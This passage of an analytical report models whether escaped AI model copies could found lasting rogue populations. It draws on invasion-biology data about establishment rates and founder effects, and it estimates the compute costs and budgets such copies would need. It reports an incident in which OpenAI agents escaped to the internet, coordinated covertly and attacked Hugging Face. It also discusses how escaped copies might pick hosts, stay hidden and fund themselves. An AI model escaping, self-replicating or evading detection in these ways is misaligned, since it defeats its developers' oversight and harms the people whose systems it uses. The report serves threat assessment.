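The 92 per cent figure assumes that each escape has an independent 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting population. The 5 per cent might instead reflect uncertainty about the defences. If they are equally likely to stop every escaped copy or to let one in ten found a population, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of fifty escapes succeeds is only about 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that the defences stop them all. If the 5 per cent is entirely doubt about whether lasting populations are possible at all, and any escape would found one if they are, the chance is 5 per cent whether one copy escapes or fifty do.

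Defenders can also learn from each escape, which lowers p, the chance that a single escape founds a lasting population. If p starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth with each escape, fifty escapes give a 40 per cent chance of a lasting population, and further escapes add almost nothing. Better models raise p. If it starts at 1 per cent and rises by a twentieth with each escape, fifty escapes give an 88 per cent chance, compared with 39 per cent if p stayed at 1 per cent. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly companies close the gaps that an escape reveals and how much more capable the next model is.

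Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders learn, but not always from the first warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's first attempt to contain its agents. In early July, OpenAI blocked one of the routes they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents were back on the internet within days. Its security team did not yet understand how the agents had been communicating. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to these tests only after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. Defences may therefore hardly improve for several incidents and then improve a great deal after a serious one, rather than improving slightly after every failure.

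The incident also shows why counting each agent as a separate trial can mislead. When one agent found a way onto the internet, it told others through an improvised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 came from one developer and shared several discoveries, so in the formula they were closer to one attempt than to 700.

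A shared weakness can make a single escape much more dangerous because many copies may get out through it at once. If fifty copies escape together and then survive or fail independently, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of founding a lasting population at R = 1.1, compared with 9 per cent for a lone copy. But if they all still depend on the flaw that let them out, one repair could stop all fifty.

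## How often introduced species establish

The calculations about repeated escapes all depend on p, the chance that one escape founds a lasting population, and nobody can yet measure p for AI. Biologists can look up how past introductions of species turned out, because people have moved animals and plants around the world for centuries, by accident and on purpose, and for some groups they kept lists of what survived. Published establishment rates range from about 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, and much of that range comes from differences in what people counted.

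### The tens rule

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. Under the rule, about one species in ten gets through each stage of an invasion. If people carry 1,000 species abroad, about 100 get loose, ten of those establish themselves and one becomes a pest. Williamson allowed a range of 5 to 20 per cent for each step. Over all three steps, that means anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in 125 transported species becomes a pest.

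The evidence for the tens rule was thin. NE CASC, a climate research centre in the north-eastern United States, traces it to small samples of species from a few places in Great Britain and Australia in *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024). Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, in a chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018), add that the figure of 10 per cent expressed the idea that most newcomers fail and was not based on any model or theory. The rule's proposers made an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* recounts that they put the establishment rate for these at 61 per cent, partly because people release them in large numbers.

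Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, collected 74 tests of the tens rule, 50 of them about establishment. They counted a test as supporting the rule if between 5 and 20 per cent of species passed the step being tested, and as contradicting it if more than 25 per cent did. Only 28 per cent of the tests supported the rule, and support was weakest for vertebrates. The later chapter in Jeschke and Heger covers 102 tests from 65 publications. On average, more than 40 per cent of introduced species established themselves, compared with the 10 per cent the rule predicts.

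Jeschke and Pyšek call the rule a "zombie idea", one that survives however often people refute it. They suggest replacing it with a 50 per cent rule for vertebrates and a 25 per cent rule for plants, invertebrates and everything else. These numbers come from averages over all three steps of an invasion, which are 51 per cent for vertebrates, 24 per cent for plants and 23 per cent for invertebrates, so they are not the shares of introduced species that establish themselves. The invertebrate average rests on only eight tests.

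### Animals that people moved

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent to find which species people had introduced to the other. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those then spread.

Jeschke and Strayer started from complete lists of native species, so their data also cover species that were never introduced. Of every 1,000 native species, roughly 50 were introduced across the Atlantic, 25 established themselves and 12 or 13 spread. The establishment rate was therefore 50 per cent of introduced species but only 2.5 per cent of all native species. Most species never became invaders because nobody moved them, and Jeschke and Strayer conclude that the best way to control invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer of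 them. The same advice would suit AI developers if half of all escapes lasted, but they can't infer that from a rate for fish and birds.

Reptiles and amphibians do about as well. In *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) collected worldwide records of successful and failed introductions for 161 amphibian and 469 reptile species. They report average success rates of 67 per cent for amphibians and 62 per cent for reptiles, and note that studies of birds and mammals also generally find rates above 40 per cent. Pooling their records gives lower rates, 56 per cent for amphibians and 47 per cent for reptiles. The averages presumably give each location equal weight, so a country with two records counts as much as one with fifty.

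Some groups of vertebrates fall short of 40 per cent. *Determinants of establishment success* compared 26 alien freshwater fish species that had established themselves in Taiwan with 92 that had not, a success rate of 22 per cent. That is still about twice the rate the tens rule predicts.

### Insects released on purpose

The most useful records come from biological control, in which scientists import an enemy of a pest and hope it will settle. They want to know whether each release worked, so they record failures too. Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, analysed a world catalogue of 1,555 releases against weeds, made in 90 countries up to 2012. Insects, which were most of the organisms released, established themselves in 918 of 1,471 releases, or 62 per cent. The true rate may be slightly higher, because Schwarzländer and colleagues counted releases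 with unknown outcomes as failures.

Counting species instead of releases raises the success rate only from 62 to 70 per cent, even though a species counts as established if it succeeds anywhere in the world. This difference is surprisingly small. Species averaged more than three releases each, and with just three releases per species, each with an independent 62 per cent chance, about 95 per cent of species would have succeeded somewhere. Part of the explanation must be that some species had many releases and others only one, but some species probably also failed everywhere they were released.

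The establishment rate also varied by period, region and type of insect. Before 1900, 37.5 per cent of releases led to an established population, compared with between 54 and 77 per cent in later periods. In the Caribbean the rate was 35 per cent. Beetles established in 67 per cent of releases, and moths and butterflies in 52 per cent.

| Group | Source | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America | Jeschke and Strayer | About half of introduced species | 50% |
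| Amphibians, worldwide | Ferreira and colleagues | 206 of 371 records | 56% |
| Reptiles, worldwide | Ferreira and colleagues | 560 of 1,201 records | 47% |
| Freshwater fish in Taiwan | *Determinants of establishment success* | 26 of 118 species | 22% |
| Weed-control insects, by release | Schwarzländer and colleagues | 918 of 1,471 releases | 62% |
| Weed-control insects, by species | Schwarzländer and colleagues | 297 of 426 species | 70% |

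Scientists chose these insects, wanted them to survive and released them where their food plant was abundant. Most introduced species lack these advantages. The closest AI equivalent is an agent that somebody releases on purpose. A copy that escapes against its developer's wishes has no such help, so the 62 per cent figure is a poor guide to its chances.

### From established to invasive

*Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024), the latest large test of the tens rule, measures how often established plants become invasive, which in the study means doing harm. Using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants, it found an average rate of between 17 and 25 per cent, so NE CASC suggests a "twenties rule" instead. This result doesn't show that one introduced plant in five establishes, because the calculation leaves out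 plants that died out after arriving.

For AI, the corresponding figure would be the share of lasting rogue populations that go on to do serious damage. That share is part of the extra premise needed to get from persistence to catastrophe, and the biological evidence suggests that populations often persist without doing serious damage. Among the weed-control releases that established and had been in place long enough to judge, only 24 per cent did heavy damage to the weed, although that was their purpose.

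Pfadenhauer and Bradley's results also show that a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one place. On some tropical islands 33 per cent of established plants became invasive, compared with 7.2 per cent on some continental mainlands. The average in the north-eastern US states and neighbouring Canadian provinces was 11.1 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that the tens rule predicts.

### Ten failures and a success

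Suppose people release a species of finch on an island eleven times over fifty years. The first ten flocks die out and the eleventh founds a lasting population. The success rate is 100 per cent if we count species, since the one species introduced became established, but about 9 per cent if we count releases, since only one of the eleven succeeded.

Most published establishment rates give the share of introduced species that established, however many times people released each one. If each release had an independent one-in-eleven chance of success, or about 9 per cent, and people released each species seven times, about 49 per cent of species would establish. A rate of 9 per cent per release is therefore compatible with Jeschke and Strayer's finding that 50 per cent of species established. The true rate per release could have been much higher if most successes came at the first or second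 attempt. Calculating it from the rate for species requires knowing how many releases there were.

The share of species that establish also tends to rise with repeated introductions. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that if a team repeated a 1990s study today with the same species, it would probably find that more of them had established, even if each introduction were no more likely to succeed. The share also tends to be higher in larger regions. A species introduced several times to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to have found suitable habitat in the United States, which has far more kinds of it.

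A developer that wants to know whether a particular escape will probably last needs the equivalent of the rate per release. The rate for species is closer to the chance that at least one of many escapes by the same model eventually succeeds somewhere on the internet. Someone who used a 50 per cent rate for species to predict the result of a single escape could greatly overestimate its chance of lasting.

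Even the success rate per release is not the rate for one individual. If each flock of finches had fifty birds, a success rate of 9 per cent per flock would come to about 0.2 per cent per bird, assuming the birds' fates were independent. The psyllid releases in New Zealand make that assumption doubtful. But group size clearly matters. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* found that success depends most on group size in the range from 10 to 100. Schwarzländer and colleagues' catalogue groups introductions even more coarsely, generally counting all batches of the same insect from the same source, released against the same weed in the same country within five years, as one release.

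### Failures nobody recorded

The second biologist could calculate the 9 per cent only because somebody had recorded all ten failures. If records of only two had survived, the rate per release would appear to be 33 per cent. If one introduction in ten succeeds, but records exist for every success and only one in nine failures, the records will show a success rate of 50 per cent.

*Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* objects to the tens rule because, in most cases, "we simply have no knowledge of the unsuccessful introductions." A flatworm that arrives in a plant pot and dies in a garden leaves no record. Failed introductions are best recorded for mammals and birds, which is why most tests of the rule use vertebrates.

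Missing records of failure probably inflate some of the higher rates. Ferreira and colleagues found that introduced reptiles and amphibians succeeded less often in Europe and North America, where they expected the data to be good, than in the world as a whole, though the rate was still above 10 per cent. Better records of failure would explain the difference, but cold winters might too, since many of these animals come from warm places. Missing records can't explain the high rates for weed-control insects, because the catalogue includes their failures, so at least some kinds of introduction do often succeed.

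It is also hard to decide what counts as success. For birds in Taiwan, *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* classed a species as established if at least one brood had left the nest, whereas earlier researchers had required at least two records of breeding. The Tresco budgerigars would pass either test, although Blackburn and colleagues do not consider them self-sustaining. Applied to AI, the one-brood test would count a population as established as soon as the founder had started one other copy. In the birth-death process with an R of 1.25, 56 per cent of founders start another copy, but only 20 per cent found a line that lasts.

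Surveying too soon causes the opposite error. Weed-control agents sometimes take many years to establish, so researchers who survey soon after a release may record a failure when the population is just too small to find.

Records of introduced animals tend to miss failures, because people notice a breeding flock of parrots but rarely notice a single parrot that died. Records of escaped AI may instead miss successes. An escaped copy may fail because a hosting company caught it, and the company may then publish a report, while a copy that survives may do so by staying hidden. A list of known escapes could therefore consist almost entirely of failures even if a fair number had succeeded.

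This makes it risky to treat the absence of a known rogue population as a series of failed escapes and compare it with the biological rates. Estimating p would require something like the weed-control catalogue, whose current online edition (Winston, Day and colleagues, 2020, *Biological Control of Weeds*) sorts releases into established, not established and unknown. For each escape, someone would have to record how many copies got out, whether they ever ran, whether they started other copies and what stopped them. Copies that investigators had lost track of would be classed as "unknown", and if there were many, the estimate would have to be a wide range.

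## Why some founders succeed and others fail

The most consistent pattern in the records of introduced species is that larger founding groups do better than smaller ones. Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006), in *Propagule pressure*, reviewed the explanations that biologists had tested up to then. Only three of 13 species characteristics and two of six habitat characteristics made a consistent difference. Propagule pressure, which is how many individuals are introduced and how often, made a significant difference in 55 of 64 cases.

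Yet only about 29 per cent of the studies took propagule pressure into account, which casts some doubt on the other explanations. People move popular species more often and in larger numbers, so a trait that makes a species popular can look like one that helps it survive. The same could happen with AI. If companies run far more copies of their newest models than of their old ones, the newest models could account for most escapes, and for most lasting populations, even if they were no better at surviving outside.

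### How much the number of founders matters

A 2018 meta-analysis led by Phillip Cassey, *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates, ranging from small-plot experiments to global surveys. Larger founding groups did better on average, however the researchers divided the results. The effect was weaker in plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner and so are less disadvantaged by arriving alone. An AI model doesn't need a partner either, so plants may be a better guide than animals, although they supplied only ten of the 96 results.

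In the eleven experiments for which the researchers had each group's outcome, ten times as many founders meant about eleven times the odds of success. If a group of ten had a 20 per cent chance, for example, a group of a hundred would have a 74 per cent chance and a lone founder about 2 per cent. Beyond about a hundred, extra founders made little difference.

A lone founder need not have any special handicap. If every founder has the same small, independent chance of starting a lasting line, ten founders have nearly ten times the chance of one, which is close to what the experiments found. Larger groups succeeded less often than independent chances would predict. In the same example, a hundred independent founders would have an 89 per cent chance instead of 74. Founders that arrive together share the same conditions, as the psyllids in New Zealand did, so their chances aren't independent.

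The 2 per cent figure is rough, because the statistical model assumes the same ratio at every group size and could fail to show a sharp drop among the smallest groups. Some of the successes may also have been temporary, since a population counted as a success if it lasted for a set period longer than one generation.

Propagule pressure applies to software almost unchanged, because much of its effect comes from chance, and a larger founding group is less likely to lose every member to bad luck. This advantage may be brief, though. Memmott and colleagues found that the size of a psyllid release mattered only during the insects' first year in the field. If the same is true of AI, a population that survives its early losses could be about as secure whether it began with one copy or thirty.

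### Small groups in the historical record

The best records of tiny founding groups come from birds introduced to new areas. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, re-analysed 832 introductions after two other biologists had argued that the number of birds made no difference. One of the disputed analyses covered only groups of two to ten birds, where success varies little because small groups generally do badly. Larger groups clearly did better over the full range of group sizes, but the smallest groups, apparently those of two to ten birds, still established populations in 64 of 227 cases (28 per cent).

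That figure, which would suggest good odds for a small group of escaped copies, is probably too high. The original records support only two of 23 published claims that a lasting bird population descended from a single release of about thirty birds or fewer. One of the unsupported claims was that two birds had been enough. Its source, a 1906 book, mentions a pair that nested in a kauri tree and whose descendants spread across the country, but it doesn't give the number of birds released. Another claim, that 10 to 20 red-whiskered bulbuls founded a population in Florida, relied on a guess that two biologists had worked out backwards from the size of the later population.

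The two claims that hold up involve 20 to 24 tree sparrows released in St Louis in 1870 and 11 to 14 canaries released on the Pacific island of Midway in 1910. People helped the canaries by removing the island's cats before the release and putting out food for years afterwards, and the birds raised about 60 young in their first season.

Claims about AI populations could be wrong in the same way. A report that thousands of rogue copies all descend from one escape would need evidence that no other copy escaped at about the same time. A developer that missed the first escape might easily have missed others.

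### Small groups that need company

Bad luck is a danger to any small group, but members of some species also survive or breed less well because there are few of them. Biologists call this an Allee effect. Haubrock and colleagues list several causes. Animals may struggle to find mates, and species that feed in groups or defend one another do so less well in small numbers.

*Host-Parasitoid Dynamics and the Success of Biological Control* distinguishes two kinds of Allee effect. In a component Allee effect, one part of an animal's life, such as mating, goes worse in a small group. In a demographic Allee effect, the whole population grows more slowly when it is small. A component effect doesn't always lead to a demographic one, because a scattered population might lose some matings but have more food for each animal, and so grow just as fast. When a demographic effect is strong, a population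 below a critical size shrinks. If the critical size is twenty, a group of fifteen will tend to decline even in an ideal habitat.

If chance is the only problem, some lone founders survive and their descendants do well. Under a strong Allee effect, populations below a critical size tend to shrink. A lone founder starts below that size and needs an unusual run of luck to get above it.

Allee effects and chance are hard to tell apart because both make small groups die out more often. Williams (2021) analysed experimental releases of a leaf beetle used against an invasive weed and concluded that both had contributed to extinctions, but could not fully separate them.

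A running copy doesn't need to find a mate, so the best-known cause of Allee effects doesn't apply. Two other causes, shared defence and cooperative feeding, could have equivalents among AI agents that warn one another or divide up work. Whether a copy needs others for these purposes depends on what one agent can do by itself.

### Inbreeding and identical copies

The descendants of a few founders soon have to mate with relatives. More animals then inherit the same gene variant from both parents, and some variants that are harmless in a single copy can cause disease or death in two. The damage can take time to appear. In the laboratory populations studied in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, three to five generations passed between introduction and extinction, and the researchers suspected that genetic problems were at least partly responsible.

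Copying a file has none of these problems. The thousandth copy of a set of weights is as good as the first, and a program can check this by comparing the two files. Some agents store their instructions and memories in text files, which could deteriorate if each generation rewrites them, but an agent can avoid that by keeping the originals.

Identical copies share every weakness. If investigators find a message that reliably makes one copy reveal what it is, the same message should work on the others, and a file scanner that recognises one stored copy will recognise any exact duplicate. A company that develops such a test can use it everywhere. Shared weaknesses hardly affect a lone founder's first few days, when nobody may be looking for it, but they lower the odds that its descendants will last.

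Uniformity need not stop a population from spreading. Marbled crayfish live in very different habitats in Europe and Madagascar, even though they are all nearly identical clones. But uniformity is probably a bigger handicap for software, because a security team can deliberately search for a shared weakness and tell other companies about it the same day, whereas a disease suited to the crayfish has to evolve or arrive by chance. Copies that switched to a different model would avoid some of the countermeasures aimed at the original, but they would no longer be the system that escaped.

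### Finding a suitable habitat

Many introductions fail because the location is unsuitable. A 2019 study in *Nature* compared how location, species traits and the circumstances of each introduction affected the success of alien birds worldwide. Blackburn and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, summarise it as finding that conditions at the location together explained more of the variation in success than anything else, although the number of founders was the most important single variable.

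These two findings are compatible, because a location has many features and each contributes something. The 832 bird introductions in the 2020 re-analysis are consistent with this. The number of founders accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the type of bird and the location raises this to 48 per cent. More than half remains unexplained, and much of that could be due to chance or to features that nobody recorded.

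Blackburn and colleagues add that even a large founding group cannot overcome a badly unsuitable environment. In less extreme cases, harsh conditions can change the effect of adding founders. In *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblanche (2021) found that adding flies in several batches raised the chance of establishment at the cold extreme and lowered it at the hot one.

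For a model, a suitable habitat is a computer with enough memory, the right chips, and an internet connection. The model must also be able to keep using it, so either somebody has to be paying for the machine or its owner must not have noticed what is running on it. A computer has to meet all these conditions at once, so a powerful machine whose owner checks every process is unsuitable, as is a neglected office computer with too little memory. Only some of the computers on the internet are therefore suitable for a large model.

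Many escaped models should be technically well matched to their new surroundings, because commercial data centres often use the same chips and software as AI developers. But they would also have to pay for computing, pass identity checks and avoid attention, which they never had to do inside the company. A cage bird released in a mild climate has a similar problem, since the temperature may suit it but it has never had to find its own food.

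Colautti and colleagues found that invading species do better in habitats with more resources and more disturbance, such as recently cleared land. The nearest equivalent to disturbed land may be a company that has just merged with another and whose staff no longer know everything that is running on its servers. An agent that found such a place could have a high R there and an R close to zero almost everywhere else.

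### Populations that began with one female

Lasting populations do sometimes descend from one animal. The marbled crayfish is the most extreme example. Its eggs develop without fertilisation (parthenogenesis), and the offspring are clones of their mother. Its history goes back to the German aquarium trade in 1995. In *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin*, Gutekunst, Maiakovska and colleagues (2021) compared its genome with those of slough crayfish, its Florida parent species, and traced its ancestry to the Everglades. They attribute the near-identical genomes of marbled crayfish around the world to descent from a single animal.

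Its descendants have spread over 100,000 square kilometres of Madagascar, an area nearly the size of Iceland. People first noticed them there in about 2006. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, confirmed 15 stable populations in nine European countries. They estimated that one small German lake contained 192,000 of the animals, give or take 67,000, and that the population could have grown to that size in less than four years.

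This is strong evidence that one founder can be enough, but weaker evidence that one escape can be. The crayfish multiplied in aquariums, where people fed and protected them, and owners then released them in many places. Some releases still seem to have failed, because Maiakovska and colleagues found that several reported appearances were temporary. The history is more like that of an open-weight model than a stolen one, because thousands of people can keep copies of an open-weight model for their own reasons, and any of them can let one loose.

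The Asian hornet in Europe is a better test of a single arrival. It was first recorded in the French department of Lot-et-Garonne in 2004. Invasive hornets in Europe carry few gene variants and belong to one maternal line, and the evidence points to very few founders, possibly a single queen that had mated with several males. Herrera, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Niche modelling and landscape genetics of the yellow‐legged hornet (Vespa velutina)*, also describe a single introduction. They found the most genetic variety in France and less towards the edges of the range, which is consistent with the hornets spreading outwards from there. A hornet from Dublin belonged to the same line, according to *The first recorded occurrence of the Asian hornet (Vespa velutina) in Ireland* (2022). A single shipment could still have carried two or three queens, so the evidence for one introduction is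 stronger than the evidence for one queen.

A mated hornet queen can found a population because she stores sperm and does not need to find a mate after she travels. Together, her offspring inherit genes from her and from every male she mated with. She also produces many offspring. *Managing incursions of Vespa velutina nigrithorax in the UK* gives an average of about 6,000 for a queen with enough protein, and reports that a colony in France can produce up to 350 new queens in a season.

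Such high numbers can be misleading about a lone queen's chances. Suppose that only one new queen in a hundred founds a successful colony, and each successful colony produces 350 new queens. R would be 3.5, but a single queen's line would have slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting. If the real odds are anything like this, hornet queens could have reached Europe many times before 2004 and died without anybody noticing.

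Another insect, a solitary European bee now common in North America, also seems to have spread there from a single founder. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* (Zayed, Constantin and Packer, 2007) compared the bee's genetic variety in North America with what different numbers of founders from France would have carried, and one mated female was the best fit. The paper also considered whether a larger founding group could have lost its variety during years without growth, but simulations of a hundred such founders did not reproduce the pattern.

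The bee succeeded despite severe inbreeding. Few variants of the gene that determines sex survived, so about 30 per cent of the eggs that should become females become sterile males. In simulations of a population with one founder, extinction and survival were both likely. Populations that grew during the first two generations then had a negligible risk of dying out. The birth-death process predicts the same pattern of early danger and later safety. Zayed and colleagues also cite deliberate releases of a single female beetle and a single female psyllid, whose descendants were still present after at least five and three years, respectively.

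*Parasites and genetic diversity in an invasive bumblebee* reports that one or two mated queens may have founded bumblebee populations in Britain and Tasmania. In *Microsatellite Data Indicate an Extreme Founder Event with a Single Female Lineage*, Abe, Matsuo and Tsuchida (2026) trace a parasitic wasp population in Japan to what was most likely one mated female. Her daughters did not have to search for mates, because wasps of this kind mate with their brothers soon after emerging. Inbreeding produces sterile males in the bumblebee but not in the wasp, which determines sex differently. Biologists first recorded the wasp in 2000, but at the one site they surveyed for long enough, its numbers began to climb only around 2018. A rogue AI population that stayed small for months would therefore not necessarily be dying out.

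Species that cannot reproduce alone or store sperm need at least one founder of each sex. Finland's white-tailed deer descend from three females and one male introduced in 1934 (Kekkonen, Wikström and Brommer, 2012, *Heterozygosity in an Isolated Population of a Large Mammal*). Any one of those females, introduced alone, would have left no descendants unless she was already pregnant.

Like the crayfish, a running copy can start others without a partner and without inbreeding. That removes one of the main reasons lone animals fail, and makes it easier to believe the weakest claim, that a lasting population *could* descend from one copy. But these examples include only the populations that survived, and a single female often fails even with deliberate help.

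Estimating the number of founders would be harder with AI. Biologists can do it for hornets because different queens carry different genes. Copies of the same weights are identical whether they came from one escape or twenty, so investigators would have to rely on server logs and any differences in the copies' instructions and memories.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent could compare hosting companies' rules and prices before it left, while animals can't research a destination in advance. A hornet queen in a shipping container ends up wherever the container goes. Planning improves an AI's odds, and it should help most in the first few days, when lone founders are most likely to fail. Flexible behaviour seems to help birds too. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* compared success rates for 688 species and linked inventing new behaviours to success in new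 places. How much planning helps an AI depends on the quality of the plans, since an agent that chooses the wrong company could lose its only server within an hour.

Fast reproduction probably also raises a founder's odds of success. Asian hornets produce new queens once a year, and each queen has to survive a winter before she can start a colony. A new AI copy needs no time to mature. If copying takes an hour and a hosting company takes a week to investigate a complaint, a founder that already has access to more machines could start several copies before anyone stops it.

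Access to those machines is a serious limit, though. A young crayfish builds its body from free food in the lake, but every new running copy needs space on a computer that already belongs to someone, and the owner can usually turn that computer off. This lowers the odds that one copy will found a lasting population, especially if the model is large.

An escaped AI copy would also face people who can investigate it. A cloud company may look into a sudden increase in its electricity use, banks can trace payments, and a developer that knows its weights are missing can warn other companies what to look for. Natural habitats have no such defence unless people provide it, as they sometimes do. EPPO's *Vespa velutina*, a record kept by a plant protection organisation, lists a single hornet worker intercepted in Ireland in 2021 and two nests destroyed there in 2025.

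Investigation lowers the odds of survival at every stage, but it could endanger a growing population more than a lone copy. A larger rogue population is still less likely to be wiped out by bad luck, as in nature, but each extra copy gives investigators another chance to find one and learn how to recognise the rest.

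## The computing power and money a copy needs

The cost of keeping a copy running depends mostly on the model's size. At late-2026 rental prices, it ranges from a few hundred dollars a month for a small model to more than $60,000 a month for one close to the frontier.

### Three sizes of model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful stand-in for a frontier model because its weights and hardware requirements are public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports that it scored 88.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored about ten points below Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

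Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) calculated that the model fills about 220 gigabytes on each of eight chips when processing a single input of the maximum length. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's equivalent. In late November, a B300 rented for about $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight would cost about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month. At that rate, the 20 or 30 chips that Goedecke estimates for Claude Mythos would cost between $158,000 and $238,000 a month.

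The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour at spot prices, which are lower because the provider can take the hardware back at short notice. Running a copy at spot prices would save about $17,000 a month but would probably raise its loss rate.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 743 billion parameters. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* lists a compressed version that needs at least 558 gigabytes of memory. Four of Nvidia's B200 chips would hold it and would cost about $38 an hour to rent.

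Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, and a compressed version fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, according to vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B*. The model can also run on a 96-gigabyte workstation card or on Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop machines. In mid-November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed typical prices of $1.46 an hour for the workstation card and $0.37 an hour for the GB10.

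| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 743 billion | 27 billion |
| Stored size, compressed | 1,560 GB | About 465 GB | About 20 GB |
| Memory needed | About 1,760 GB | 558 GB | 24 GB |
| Hardware | Eight B300s | Four B200s | One card |
| Rent per hour | $87 | $38 | $0.37 to $1.46 |
| Rent per month | $63,000 | $28,000 | $270 to $1,060 |

These rents are approximate. For the older H100 chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, nearly 30 per cent more than the $2.74 that customers were paying according to one index.

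### What compression saves

Compression, or quantisation, means storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes and a 4-bit number half a byte, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage by at most three quarters. The saving is usually smaller because engineers leave the more sensitive parts of the model uncompressed. Lna-Lab's *Qwen3.6-27B-NVFP4 Model Card* reports a reduction from 55.6 to 19.7 gigabytes, with the part of the model that handles images kept at 16 bits.

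GLM-5.2 needs at least 1,786 gigabytes of memory with its weights at 16 bits, 893 at 8 bits and 558 with most of them at 4 bits. B200 chips usually come eight to a server, so the three versions need two servers, one server and half a server. Renting these would cost about $111,000, $56,000 and $28,000 a month.

How much ability a model loses depends on how its weights are compressed. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is almost as accurate as the 8-bit version. The hosting company FriendliAI warns that rounding each weight to the nearest available value does more damage than using sample data to limit the errors or training the model to work at low precision. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at low precision and released it at 4 bits, so it is already compressed at 1.56 terabytes. Making it much smaller would cause a greater loss of ability.

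Compression that only slightly lowers an escaped agent's test scores may still make it fail far more often on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99.9 per cent of the time, and compression lowers this to 99.8 per cent. Its score on a test of single steps would barely change, but on a 500-step task where any mistake means failure, its success rate would fall from 61 to 37 per cent.

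### A copy's budget

Suppose a copy earns r dollars a month and costs c dollars a month to run, and starting another copy costs S dollars. If r is greater than c, the copy can pay for another after S/(r − c) months. If r is less than c, a copy with M dollars in reserve runs out of money and fails after M/(c − r) months.

A population could grow if, for example, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B cost $1,100 a month to run, roughly the rent of the 96-gigabyte card, and earned $1,600 a month. If it gave each new copy $2,000 to start with, it could pay for one every four months. If every copy survived and did the same, there would be eight copies after a year.

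But some copies would stop before they had saved enough. Let s be the chance that a copy lasts long enough to pay for its next one. If the risk of being lost stays constant, and a copy's savings disappear with it, the average number of copies it starts is:

R = s + s² + s³ + … = s/(1 − s)

R is above one only if s, a copy's chance of surviving until it can afford another, is above one half. Suppose a copy needs four months to earn enough. If copies last ten months on average, 67 per cent survive that long and R is about 2, which gives a population started by one copy about an even chance of lasting. If copies last five months on average, R is only 0.8 and the population dies out, even though the average copy lives longer than four months.

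A copy of Kimi K3 that costs $63,000 a month would fail if it earned $40,000 a month and had $50,000 in reserve. It would lose $23,000 a month and run out of money in just over two months, despite earning 25 times as much as the small copy.

The small copy's budget is fragile too. Its $2,000 would not cover two months without income, and rents could rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. If the small copy's costs rose by 40 per cent, it would clear only $60 a month and need 33 months to pay for another copy.

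For large models, upfront costs can be a bigger obstacle than rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* notes that longer contracts typically require a 25 per cent prepayment. At the November price, the prepayment for a year's use of eight B300s would be about $190,000.

### Whether agents can earn enough

The earnings in both examples are assumptions, and there is little direct evidence about what an agent could earn with no human help. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold some goods for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. By the end of that year, newer versions of Claude had mostly stopped losing money, but people still provided the space and stocked the shelves.

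Models have improved a lot since then, and tests of professional work suggest that they could do some jobs people pay for. Kimi K3 scored 54.3 on JobBench and passed 28.3 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, while GLM-5.2 scored 43.4 and passed 20.4 per cent. But in these tests somebody else supplies the work. An escaped agent would also have to find customers, gain their trust and get paid.

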